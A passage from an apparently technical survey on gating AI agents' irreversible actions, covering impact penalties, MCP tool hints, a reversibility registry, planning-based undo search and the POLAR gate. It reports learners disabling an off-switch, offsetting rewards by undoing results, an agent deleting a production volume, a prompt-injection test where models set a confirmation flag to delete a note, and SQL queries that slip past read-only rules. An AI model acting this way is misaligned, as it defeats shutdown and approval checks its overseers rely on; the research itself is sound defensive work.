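The score also depends on how finely the world is divided into states. Suppose that, besides "deleted", a scratch file has ten possible states, all reachable from one another, and a customer database has only two, "present" and "present with backup". Deleting the scratch file makes ten of its eleven states unreachable and scores 10/11, while deleting the database scores 2/3. Krakovna and colleagues note that people care more about some states than others and suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. Choosing those weights would amount to judging severity, which counting states leaves out.

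### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a list of goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, asks how much an action changes the learner's ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with its task. For each goal *i*, let Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward the learner could earn on that goal if it took action *a* now and then pursued the goal as well as possible. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The learner's reward becomes

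R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ|Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

The upper sum is the total change in the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, and dividing by the lower sum makes the penalty independent of the units in which the goals are scored. The idea is that the designers don't know the correct goal, but an action that ruins it will usually ruin many others. Spilling paint in a factory, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. The auxiliary goals can therefore be random, and five were enough in one test.

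Relative reachability penalizes an agent only for losing options, whereas attainable utility preservation also penalizes it for gaining them. Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, publishing a file and reconfiguring a website, with expected rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 if it does nothing. Deleting the file reduces the first to zero, for a penalty of 0.8. Obtaining an administrator's access token might raise the second from 0.2 to 0.9, for a penalty of 0.7, although the agent has not lost any options.

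Turner and colleagues had shutdown in mind when they chose to penalize gains in what a learner can achieve as well as losses. A learner that expects to be switched off can achieve more by disabling the switch, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. In their test, the learner penalized only for losses disabled the switch, as did the one using relative reachability. The learner using the full method left the switch alone, provided it could plan several steps ahead. However, Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing gains can also discourage a learner from making improvements people want.

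*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended the method from small grids to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The learner earned rewards for creating or removing cells of one colour, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green patterns that did not affect its reward. It had only one auxiliary goal, derived automatically from random play. The table compares the learner trained with and without the penalty.

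| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

The penalty reduced side effects in all four tasks, by between a quarter and almost three quarters, and reduced the reward in only one. But the researchers mostly evaluated the learners in the same environments used for training. A high enough penalty made the learner stop moving altogether.

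### Choosing what to compare with

Both penalties need a baseline, and the obvious choices create incentives for unwanted behavior. Krakovna and colleagues tested three of these baselines in small environments designed to expose the problems.

| Baseline | The current state is compared with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state in which the learner began | Interference: the learner prevents changes made by others |
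| Inaction | The state that would exist now if the learner had never acted | Offsetting: the learner earns its reward and then undoes the result |
| Stepwise inaction | The state that would exist if the learner had done nothing in place of its latest action | Delayed effects need extra work; harm that would follow from doing nothing goes uncharged |

In the test for interference, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a customer, who would eat it. Eating is irreversible, so it made the starting state unreachable. Learners penalised for options lost relative to the starting state took the sushi off the belt, although it was not in their way. An agent penalised in the same way while editing a shared document would have a similar incentive to revert a colleague's correction. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring an old copy also undid later work.

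In the test for offsetting, a vase on the belt would break when it reached the end, and the learner earned a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the learner had never acted, so the inaction baseline counted an intact vase as a deviation for the rest of the episode. Several learners took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. An agent told to cancel a subscription before it renews would have the same incentive to cancel it, report success and sign up again.

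Stepwise inaction penalizes each action once, when the learner takes it, so the learner gains nothing by reversing it later. Comparing only the states immediately after acting and after doing nothing would miss delayed effects. Putting a vase on the belt does no immediate damage, just as scheduling an email for Monday changes nobody's inbox on Friday. To detect such effects, the method simulates what would follow from the action and from inaction, assuming the learner does nothing further in either case, and compares the two futures step by step. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both passed Krakovna and colleagues' vase, sushi and box tests with this baseline. The researchers present these tests as a bare minimum and do not claim to have found every bad incentive.

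Doing nothing isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If an agent's side effects are measured against that crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Halting a software agent between a debit and its matching credit is also harmful.

Naiff and Goel (2023) argue in *Low-impact agency* that some offsetting is desirable. For example, a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. Reversing a change long afterwards is more dangerous, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. Compensating actions are a desirable form of offsetting, but a stepwise baseline gives no credit for them. If an agent books the wrong hotel and then cancels, it receives a penalty for the booking, and cancelling does not reduce that penalty. Attainable utility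 preservation may add a second penalty, because cancelling also changes what the agent can do.

### How reachability differs from the four classes

Reachability corresponds well to the reversible and irreversible classes of agent actions. An action that changes nothing scores 0, and without discounting, so does one with an exact undo. Compensable actions have no direct counterpart. Suppose a customer returns a shop's mistaken refund. If the state description lists every account entry, the prior state is unreachable and the refund looks as irreversible as a deletion, but if it lists only balances, the repayment is an exact undo. The formula can't determine whether the parties accept the outcome as equivalent, so the state description has to include that beforehand. Relative reachability represents partial mitigation a little better because it can fall between 0 and 1, but it counts states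 and doesn't measure how much harm a further action would prevent.

Every measure of reachability depends on a policy, just as recovery depends on the principal. Krakovna and colleagues use the best policy available to the learner, Eysenbach and colleagues use the reset policy it has learned so far, and Rahaman and colleagues use random actions. The same deletion could get a different result under each measure, and none would cover what a provider's support staff could do, which was what mattered in the PocketOS case.

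The largest obstacle to using these methods on live services is how they obtain their numbers. Krakovna and colleagues compute reachability between every pair of states and use a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened without the learner. They say the exact measure isn't practical for anything more complex than a grid world. Attainable utility preservation avoids listing every pair, but its learner in SafeLife trained for five million steps, taking random actions for the first 100,000, and Turner and colleagues note that it can still make serious mistakes during training. An agent on a live service can't be allowed to learn which deletions matter by deleting customers' databases at random. A company could train the agent on a simulated copy of its systems, but the copy would have to reproduce the facts that determine an action's class, such as how long a provider keeps deleted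 data and who has opened an email.

### Impact penalties for language-model agents

Researchers still use parts of this work. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction as its baseline for penalising negative side effects. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), however, research on language-model agents has mostly looked at side effects during evaluation, for instance by running an agent with simulated tools.

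*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports an experiment in which language-model agents could grant one another favours, some of which were traps that could harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours reduced the share of granted traps that caused harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, so part of the improvement came from helping less. The researchers also tried automatic feedback about downstream errors caused by earlier actions, and their results suggest that it can help agents keep granting favours while carrying them out more safely. The penalty applied to harm that the researchers had defined in advance, whereas relative reachability and attainable utility preservation were meant to work without such a definition.

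Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, stay closer to the formula for attainable utility preservation. They keep its sum of absolute differences from a baseline action, but replace the learned values for auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers. An overseer can be any program that gives an action a number, including a small language model. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

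U(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ|*qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *qᵢ*(*s*, *a*₀)|

where U is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is, *qᵢ* is the score from overseer *i*, and *a*₀ is the cautious baseline action. This avoids training on millions of attempts, since a language model can score an action it has never seen anyone take. It also changes what the penalty measures, from lost options to differences in the overseers' opinions.

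The weight λ adjusts itself. It rises after an action that causes a violation and falls after one that doesn't, by amounts that push the long-run rate of violations towards a target the user has chosen. Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or harming others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five overseers running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The results are for one game, with ten runs of 100 steps at each setting:

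| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The rates were close to their targets, and the loosest target cut violations by about 40 per cent with no clear loss of reward. Sonnet judged what counted as a violation, and the baseline was the action it judged to have the fewest violations, so the rate in the first row is 0 per cent by construction.

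None of the five overseers in the game scored reversibility, although the formula would work with one that did. The way λ adjusts would still suit irreversible actions poorly, because it relies on someone observing the harm after each step, and the guarantee concerns the average rate over a long run. Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should be used alongside checks on individual actions. If an agent deleted a company's only copy of its order data, λ would rise and the agent would be more careful next time, but this would not restore the data.

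## Labels attached to tools in advance

The reinforcement learners had to try actions to find out which ones they could undo, but people often already know this about a tool or can find it in the tool's documentation or code. They can record a class for each tool in advance, and the harness can look it up before running a call. Rules can adjust the class when an argument makes a call safer, and a tool without a record is classed as irreversible.

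### The Model Context Protocol's hints

Under the Model Context Protocol, a server offers tools and a client, which is part of the harness, calls them. Since March 2025 a server's author has been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, a reference page for programmers, defines them:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if the author leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
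| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| Destructive | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds things | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that aren't read-only.

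All four defaults are cautious, so a client that follows them assumes that a tool without hints changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and can reach outsiders. An author who wants the client to treat a tool as safe has to set the hints explicitly.

The protocol has no way of checking a declaration, so a server could declare a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. Model Context Protocol (2025), the specification of tools, therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The usefulness of untrusted hints has been in question since the original proposal. Model Context Protocol (2026), a blog post about the hints, quotes Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondering how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". The designers compromised by calling every field a hint and letting each client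 decide how much weight to give it. A company that runs its own servers can reasonably let their hints decide when to ask for approval, but someone who has installed an unfamiliar server from the internet has only its author's word that the hints are accurate.

The same post distinguishes a hint from a contract. A hint is still useful even if some servers get it wrong. If safety depends on a label being true, something has to enforce it, such as access permissions or a sandbox that limits what the tool can reach.

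Even honest hints don't indicate whether anyone can undo an action. The shop's email to 400 customers only adds messages to mailboxes, so the email tool's author could truthfully declare it non-destructive. Deleting a storage volume is destructive, although Railway's customers may have 48 hours to cancel the deletion. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists eight capabilities that a harness may need from its tools to keep a failed workflow consistent, such as a way to learn whether a timed-out call took effect. The hints partly cover one of the eight, whether a call is safe to repeat. They have no field for compensation, so a booking tool's author can't use them to specify the cancellation tool, fee or deadline.

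### Records, argument rules and the worst-case default

Waghmare and Sufi's registry replaces the four hints with a fuller record, which people outside the server can write. Each record links to evidence about the tool and gives it a class from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), with a reason. It can also include a compensating action, a recovery window and a note that the tool discloses information. Waghmare and Sufi's program then classifies a call as follows:

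1. If the registry has a record for the tool, the program goes through the record's argument rules in order and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, the tool keeps the class of its broadest effect.
2. If there is no record but the operator trusts the server, the program translates the server's hints into a class.
3. Otherwise the call is R4.

The operator can override a class for a documented reason, but can't lower the class of a disclosure. By default, the accompanying gate prompts a person about R2, R3 and R4, and leaves R0 and R1 to the client's existing permission rules.

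Rules that lower a class are the risky ones. For example, a rule that puts every query beginning with SELECT in R0, as read-only, would misclassify some queries that change data. `SELECT close_old_orders()` calls a function that could delete a thousand rows. If the tool accepts several statements at once, `SELECT 1; DELETE FROM orders` would also pass as read-only. A filter that searches for the word DELETE would stop the second query but miss the first, where the word appears only in the function's stored definition.

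Waghmare and Sufi advise against lowering a class just because a query contains no obviously dangerous word. A safer rule for the shop might accept only queries that fetch one order by its number. Waghmare and Sufi ran three simple queries on a PostgreSQL database and found the rows unchanged, but they don't claim that this holds for every query. Giving the agent a database account that can't write would protect the shop better, though the agent could still change data if the account can call functions that run with their owner's permissions.

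### Comparing the hints with the registry

The version of the registry that Waghmare and Sufi evaluated covers 536 tools on 20 servers. They found comparable hints for 481 of these tools and translated them into classes. A read-only tool became R0. Any other open-world tool became R4. A closed-world tool became R3 if it was destructive and R1 if it wasn't. The table compares the registry's classes with the translated hints:

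| Registry class | Tools (share) | Hints give R0 | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | No comparable hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 (62.1%) | 280 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 30 |
| R1, restorable | 31 (5.8%) | 2 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 16 | 3 |
| R2, compensable | 18 (3.4%) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 5 |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 (7.3%) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 32 | 0 |
| R4, irreversible | 115 (21.5%) | 10 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 73 | 17 |

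More than half of the 203 tools that have some effect are in R4. The share of agents' changes that are irreversible may differ, because the table classifies each tool by its broadest effect and an agent may call one tool a hundred times and another never. Waghmare and Sufi also describe the classes as draft judgments they made with AI assistance.

The hints and the registry gave the same class to 363 tools and different classes to 118. Where they differed, the hints gave the higher class to 85 tools and the lower class to 33. Most of the matches were for reading, with 280 tools that both put in R0. Of the 178 comparable tools that the registry puts above R0, only 83 matched. The hints are therefore fairly good at separating reads from changes but poor at ranking the changes.

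All 13 comparable R2 tools got a different class from the hints, because no combination of hints translates to R2. Any combination Waghmare and Sufi assigned to it would have been a guess, since the hints contain nothing about compensation. The combination that translates to R1, a closed-world tool that only adds things, was also unreliable. The registry puts ten of the 18 tools with those hints in R2 or higher, because a tool that destroys nothing may still make a change that is hard to take back.

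These differences matter most at the threshold where a gate starts to require approval. If a gate requires approval from R2 upwards, its decision on 61 tools depends on whether it uses the hints or the registry. With the hints, it would require approval for 41 tools that it would let through with the registry. It would also let through 20 tools that need approval according to the registry, which is more worrying. Fourteen of the 20 are in R4, and ten of those 14 have hints that translate to read-only. Disclosure may explain some of them, because a tool can leave its own environment unchanged and still pass information to an outsider. Waghmare and Sufi don't treat either set of labels as correct, so the 20 are disagreements to investigate, not confirmed false negatives.

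### Testing the program and testing the labels

Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks of their argument rules, covering 58 lowering rules for 40 tools. The inputs included ordinary values, missing arguments, arguments of the wrong type and some awkward web addresses and database queries. The program chose the expected class and rule every time.

The expected answers in the checks come from the rules. If a rule wrongly put every SELECT query in R0, the corresponding check would expect R0 and the program would pass. The program's perfect score shows that it follows its rules, but not that the rules are right.

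For a separate review of the classes, Waghmare and Sufi drew 150 tools from the registry, including every tool in R1 and R2. The reviewer rated 148 and left two unrated for lack of evidence.

| Registry class | Tools in the sample | Same rating | Higher rating | Lower rating | Not rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 | 18 | 5 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
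| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 150 | 75 | 67 | 6 | 2 |

Half the ratings matched the registry, but the sample heavily overrepresented the middle classes. Weighting each class by its size in the registry raises the match to about 74 per cent, mainly because the registry contains so many reads. In the three middle classes, where the distinctions are hardest, only 17 of 80 ratings matched.

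The sample contained all 31 tools that the registry labels R1, but the reviewer gave only one of them that rating, along with one tool from another class. The difference affects what the agent may do alone, because R1 is the highest class that doesn't trigger a prompt from the gate. Under the reviewer's ratings, the gate would prompt for 36 tools that the registry allows to run under the client's own rules, 30 labelled R1 and six labelled R0.

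Neither side is clearly wrong. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. Both depend on where the tool runs, which a reviewer can't tell from the tool's definition.

The review is also weak evidence that the matching classes are correct. Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, was the reviewer. He gave the first nine ratings interactively, with explanations, and approved the other 139 in batches from an AI system's suggestions. AI had also helped draft the registry, so some matches could be the same mistake made twice. Waghmare and Sufi planned a three-person agreement study but didn't carry it out, and they don't present the review as independent agreement. The mismatches are more informative than the matches because they arose even though the same small team applied its own definitions with the same kind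 of help.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a more independent procedure for a simpler question, whether a tool is destructive. They gave the source code of 366 tools to two language models from different companies, without showing either model the other's answers. The models agreed on 89 per cent of the tools. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers, discussing each one until they agreed on a label. The people were sure about 56, and the models' label matched theirs for 51. In the other five cases, the models had labelled an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The results suggest that raters who read the code can agree fairly well on a yes-or-no label and that their errors tend to be cautious, but they don't show that raters could agree on five classes.

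### How many tools have labels

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the protocol's official registry, a public list that doesn't classify tools. The sample covered only servers that run on the user's own machine. About half of them started, and 58.8 per cent of the 2,766 tools they offered had no hints. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers the figure was 41.5 per cent, so studies of popular servers make labelling look more common than it is. Labelling was also all or nothing, with 72 servers giving hints for every tool and 122 giving none.

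Trofimov and Novikov counted 98,291 tools on remote servers and found that only 26 per cent had no hints. But a single publisher accounted for 45 per cent of the tools and had filled in all four hints for every one. Without that publisher, the share with no hints rises to 47.2 per cent. The destructive hint, the one closest to reversibility, appeared on 65.8 per cent of all tools, but most of those were also marked read-only, which makes the destructive hint meaningless. Only 12.9 per cent had a destructive hint that applied, and 3.1 per cent were marked destructive. Trofimov and Novikov add that a hint's presence is poor evidence that anyone chose its value.

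Few harnesses use the hints. Yao and colleagues traced how 41 open-source harnesses and agent-building kits handle an ordinary tool call by default. In 32, the call runs without approval. Seven ask a person first, one uses a language model to decide, and only Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, decides from the hints. Marking a deletion tool as destructive therefore usually has no effect on how a harness handles it.

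### What a worst-case default would cost

Yao and colleagues also estimated what would happen if every harness followed the protocol's cautious defaults and asked about any tool not declared read-only or non-destructive. They combined a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications, and counted the combinations in which the call would run without an enforced approval:

| Rule in the applications | Destructive tools that run without approval | Harmless tools that trigger a question |
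|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 32.5% |
| Ask unless the tool is declared safe | 5.4% | 82.6% |

The worst-case default would close most of the gap, but users would face many more questions. The right-hand column covers only tools that a program flagged as possibly destructive and that turned out not to be, so it leaves out most tools that only read data. Yao and colleagues counted combinations of tools and applications, not calls, and the number of questions in a working day would depend on which tools an agent used.

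The remaining 5.4 per cent are destructive tools whose hints mark them as read-only or non-destructive. The program had missed many destructive tools, and including these raises the estimate to at least 10.6 per cent across all 41 harnesses and kits. Some tool authors may have misunderstood the hints, and others may have copied them from a template.

A worst-case default would also give tool authors a reason to mislabel. Users would be interrupted at every call to a tool without hints, but not at calls to a tool declared non-destructive. This would encourage accurate labels on harmless tools, but also false ones on destructive tools. At present this incentive is weak because few harnesses read the hints.

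Records written by an outside party, as in Waghmare and Sufi's registry, avoid this conflict of interest, but someone has to write them. The registry covers 536 tools, about half a per cent of the number Trofimov and Novikov counted, and Afsar reports that the protocol's official list grew from 16,548 to 24,135 servers in 39 days. A registry of popular servers would cover a larger share of actual use than these counts suggest. Tools outside the registry would depend on trusted hints or be classed as R4.

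### Labels that no longer match the tool

A label describes the tool as it was when someone wrote the record. Railway changed its old deletion call within days of the PocketOS incident, so a record that correctly classed the call as irreversible in April would have been too strict in May. The opposite change would be more dangerous, because if a provider stopped keeping deleted volumes, the record would still describe a recovery window that no longer existed. The protocol lets a server notify clients when its list of tools changes, but a server can change what a tool does without changing the tool's name or description.

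Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare the descriptions and code of 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers, and found inconsistencies in 9.93 per cent of the tools. To reduce bias from the wording of the question, they asked the model once whether the description matched the code and once whether it didn't, then had it settle any conflict between its answers. In one illustration, a weather tool also saves the city that the user asked about, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service, but someone who labelled it from its description would put it in R0.

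The 9.93 per cent overstates the problem for reversibility, because the most common inconsistency was a description that covered more than the code could do. If a search tool is described as covering cloud files but searches only the local disk, there is nothing to undo. The inconsistencies that matter here, undeclared changes and disclosures, are a smaller group. Shi and colleagues attribute some mismatches to ordinary causes, such as documentation that nobody updated when the code changed. Careful code review would catch many of them, but a client that uses a remote server usually has no access to the code.

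### What fixed labels are good for

People can inspect and dispute a written label. The registry's record for the Git commit tool gave a soft reset as the undo, so Waghmare and Sufi could run it and find the case in which it failed. The program also classifies each call using only the record and the call's arguments, so the same call under the same record always gets the same class.

The label's third advantage is that it is in the harness, so neither the model nor anything it reads during a task can change it. Yao and colleagues tested a weaker safeguard, a deletion tool that ran only if the call included a confirmation flag. They planted an instruction in the text the agents read, telling them to delete an extra note. Even when the planted text didn't mention the flag, 127 of the 169 attempts to delete the note succeeded, because the models set the flag themselves.

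This protection covers only calls that go through labelled tools. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume with a request sent straight to Railway, so the gate would not have consulted even a careful record for a "delete volume" tool. A tool that runs shell commands can do almost anything, so no single label suits it. If it is labelled R4, the gate requires approval before every directory listing. Rules that lower the class for particular commands have the same problem as the rule for SELECT.

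Model Context Protocol reports that a working group on the hints is discussing whether servers should evaluate some of them at run time. A server that knew the arguments and the current state could then report, for example, that a particular volume would remain recoverable for 48 hours. The hints would be stale much less often and could take the arguments into account, but the client would still have to trust the server.

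## Searching for an undo plan before acting

A harness that uses labels depends on someone's earlier judgement of each tool. A stricter rule counts an action as reversible only if a program can find, before the action runs, a sequence of further actions that would undo it. If the search finds nothing, the gate treats the action as irreversible, even though an undo may exist that the program doesn't know about. This kind of search comes from automated planning, a field of computer science that builds programs to work out which actions lead from a starting state to a goal.

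### Preconditions, effects and reverse plans

A planning program works from a description of the world that lists variables, such as a truck's location, and the actions that can change them. Each action has a precondition and effects. The precondition is the values certain variables must have before the action can run, and the effects are the values the action sets.

*Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) uses the example of a truck on one-way roads. After driving from A to B, the truck cannot drive straight back, but if there are roads from B to C and from C to A, those two drives form a reverse plan. If no route leads from B to A, the drive from A to B is irreversible.

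Write γ(*s*, *a*) for the state that results from taking action *a* in state *s*. The action is reversible in *s* if some sequence of actions π satisfies

γ(γ(*s*, *a*), π) = *s*

This is the test for a simple undo, *u*(*a*(*s*)) = *s*, except that the undo can now take several steps and a program searches for it. The two states have to match only on the variables in the description. If the description leaves out the truck's fuel, the round trip through C counts as an exact undo.

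### One plan for every state, or one for each

An action is universally reversible if it has a reverse plan in every state in which it can run. It is uniformly reversible if the same plan works in all states under consideration. Setting a flag is universally reversible but not uniformly so, because the right undo depends on whether the flag was already set. If the action's precondition required the flag to be off, unsetting it would always be the right undo.

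Chrpa and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an action's precondition mentions every variable it changes, and every variable has at least two possible values. The action then has one reverse plan for all states if and only if some reverse plan uses only the variables in the precondition. A plan that involved any other variable would always leave it at one particular value, which would be wrong for states where it started with another. The program can therefore ignore all other variables and search a much smaller space. If this simplified space has no path back to the starting state, the action is irreversible in every state.

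The truck example becomes harder if each location has room for only one truck. Driving from A to B doesn't require C to be free, but returning from B through C does. The same reverse plan still works whenever C is free, so the label "reversible" needs that condition attached. Waghmare and Sufi reached a similar conclusion about the Git commit tool, whose usual undo failed if the agent had committed in the middle of a merge.

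### Actions with uncertain outcomes

An agent can't be sure what a tool call will do. For actions with several possible outcomes, *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of reversibility. An action is weakly reversible if, after every outcome, some route back to the original state could succeed, and strongly reversible if some policy is guaranteed to get back, whatever the outcomes along the way.

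*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) adds a budget to both definitions. Its example is a shopping agent for which returning an item costs 10 and every other action costs 1. When the agent tries to add an item to the cart, the item either goes in or becomes unavailable. The agent can undo the first outcome by removing the item and the second by searching again, so the undo never costs more than 1.

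After placing the order, by contrast, the agent can get back to the state with the item in the cart only by cancelling or returning the order, searching again and adding the item again. That costs at least 3 if the item hasn't shipped and at least 12 if it has. Adding the item may also fail, sending the agent back to searching, and this can happen any number of times. The agent is still guaranteed to reach that state under the usual assumption that an action repeated forever eventually produces each of its outcomes, but the cost has no upper limit. That assumption fails if the seller has permanently run out of stock.

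Canonaco and colleagues suggest letting an agent act alone when the guaranteed cost of undoing an action is small, and having it ask a person otherwise. Their definition also counts some compensable actions as reversible. The description of the shop includes only the status of the purchase, so returning an item for a fee can restore exactly the same state, with the fee counted in the budget.

### How hard the search is

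Testing reversibility is as hard as planning. Adding two actions turns any planning problem into a reversibility test. One action leads from a special blank state to the problem's starting state, and the other leads from any goal state back to the blank state. The first action is reversible exactly when the problem has a solution, because the only way back to the blank state is through a goal. A fast test for reversibility would therefore also quickly determine whether any planning problem has a solution.

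Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, showed that even when the reverse plan must be short, checking whether an action is reversible is harder than finding a short plan to a goal. Their later paper, *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, extended the theory to actions with parameters, such as loading any package onto any truck. Such actions are closer to an agent's tools, since a refund tool, for example, accepts any order number.

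| Question | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Can an action with a certain outcome be undone? | PSPACE-complete: a moderate amount of memory is enough, but every known method can take exponential time |
| Could an action with uncertain outcomes be undone? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is the undo of such an action guaranteed? | EXPTIME-complete: some cases must take exponential time |
| Does one policy guarantee it for all the starting states? | At least as hard as the previous question; exact difficulty unknown |
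| Can an action with parameters be undone, for a fixed set of objects? | EXPSPACE-complete: some cases need exponential memory |
| The same, for any number of objects and any logical condition on the starting state | Undecidable: no program can answer every case |

For agents' tools, an undo that must work in every state is easier to check than the last two rows suggest. Morak and colleagues show that a program can test whether one sequence of actions undoes a parameterised action in all states by using a single set of stand-in objects, and the answer holds for every other set. For example, unloading a package reverses loading it, whichever package and truck are involved.

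The table gives worst cases, and actual searches may be much quicker. Canonaco and colleagues tested all 1,871 actions in a collection of planning problems, and no search ran out of time. They found a possible way back for 900 actions and proved that 158 were irreversible in every state. For 383 of the 900, a return was guaranteed within a limited number of actions, never more than two. For another 506, a return was guaranteed but with no limit on the number of actions, and 504 of those came from a single problem set.

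The remaining 813 actions (43 per cent) stayed unclassified. Canonaco and colleagues had searched only the variables in each action's precondition, which Chrpa and colleagues' result allows when looking for an undo that works in all states. An action with no undo under that restriction may still have one that works in most states or that involves other variables. Even in these small worlds, where every action was completely described, a gate that approved only actions proven reversible would have refused many without evidence that they were irreversible.

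### A planner for cloud operations

*Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2012) applied planning to a system that people used at work, Amazon's rented servers, which companies create, connect and delete with a fixed set of commands. Weber and colleagues warned that a few wrong calls could delete a disk volume in a production environment. In 2026, an agent at PocketOS did this with a single call.

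Weber and colleagues ran into the problem while developing a product. After trying something out on Amazon's cloud, they wanted to return to the original state, and a failure could leave the rented resources in an arbitrary state. They give examples of commands that can be hard to undo. Attaching a disk volume to a running machine is no problem, but detaching it might be. Changing a scaling rule also affects how many machines are running, so restoring the old rule may not be enough.

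*Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2013) describes a method based on an abstract model of what each command does. Before anyone runs a command, the method checks whether it can be undone. If a set of commands passes, the method guarantees that any sequence of them can be undone. Otherwise, it reports which commands failed and why. While the system is running, a tool can warn a user who is about to run an irreversible command. If the user later wants to return to an earlier state, a planner finds a sequence of commands that restores it.

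The researchers replaced commands that have no undo with stand-ins. For example, a tool could mark a volume as deleted and delete it only when the user gives a separate commit command. Railway's 48-hour delay and the outbox in Chen and colleagues' prototype also turn an irreversible action into one that someone can still cancel.

*Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) replaced the one-by-one check of starting states with a planner that can reason about many possible states at once. The paper also tested a looser goal, whether a user can always get back to a state at least as good as the original. This is close to compensation if someone has specified which states count as better. The paper reports that such planners were often effective, both on standard planning problems and in a cloud application.

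The guarantee depends on how accurately the commands are modelled. *Rollback Mechanisms for Cloud Management APIs Using AI Planning*, a later paper on the same approach, notes that cloud customers can see only part of the provider's systems and control them only indirectly. A planner working for PocketOS would have had no information about Railway's surviving copy.

### How POLAR scores a call

POLAR, the system by Kang and colleagues, puts a search for an undo in front of a language-model agent. It is much simpler than a planner. An author writes down, for each tool that changes something, how the change can be reversed. Each of these relations has a weight *w*, a number up to 1 that expresses the author's confidence in it. The relations fall into five tiers:

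| Tier | What the author declares | Example | Score of the undo step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another tool exactly reverses this one | None among the airline tools | *w* |
| 2 | The change is reversible while a stated limit holds | Changing the bags on a reservation | *w* if the limit holds, otherwise 0 |
| 3 | Another action compensates, at a named loss | Changing flights, with a price difference to pay | *w* × (1 − loss) |
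| 4 | The tool uses up something irreplaceable | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| 5 | The effect leaves the system | Emailing a certificate; handing a customer over to a human agent | 0 |

Calls that only read data skip the check. For any other call, the gate goes through four steps:

1. It rebuilds the current state from the database and the record of calls that have already run. It doesn't rely on the model's account of what has happened.
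2. Starting with the most recent proposed call, it looks up the relations that could reverse each one. It ignores any relation that the authors have withdrawn or disputed, or that a language model drafted and no person has approved.
3. It combines the matching steps into candidate undo plans and gives each plan the score of its weakest step.
4. It lets the call through if some plan scores at least 0.80. Otherwise it replaces the agent's message with a fixed refusal and records which step failed.

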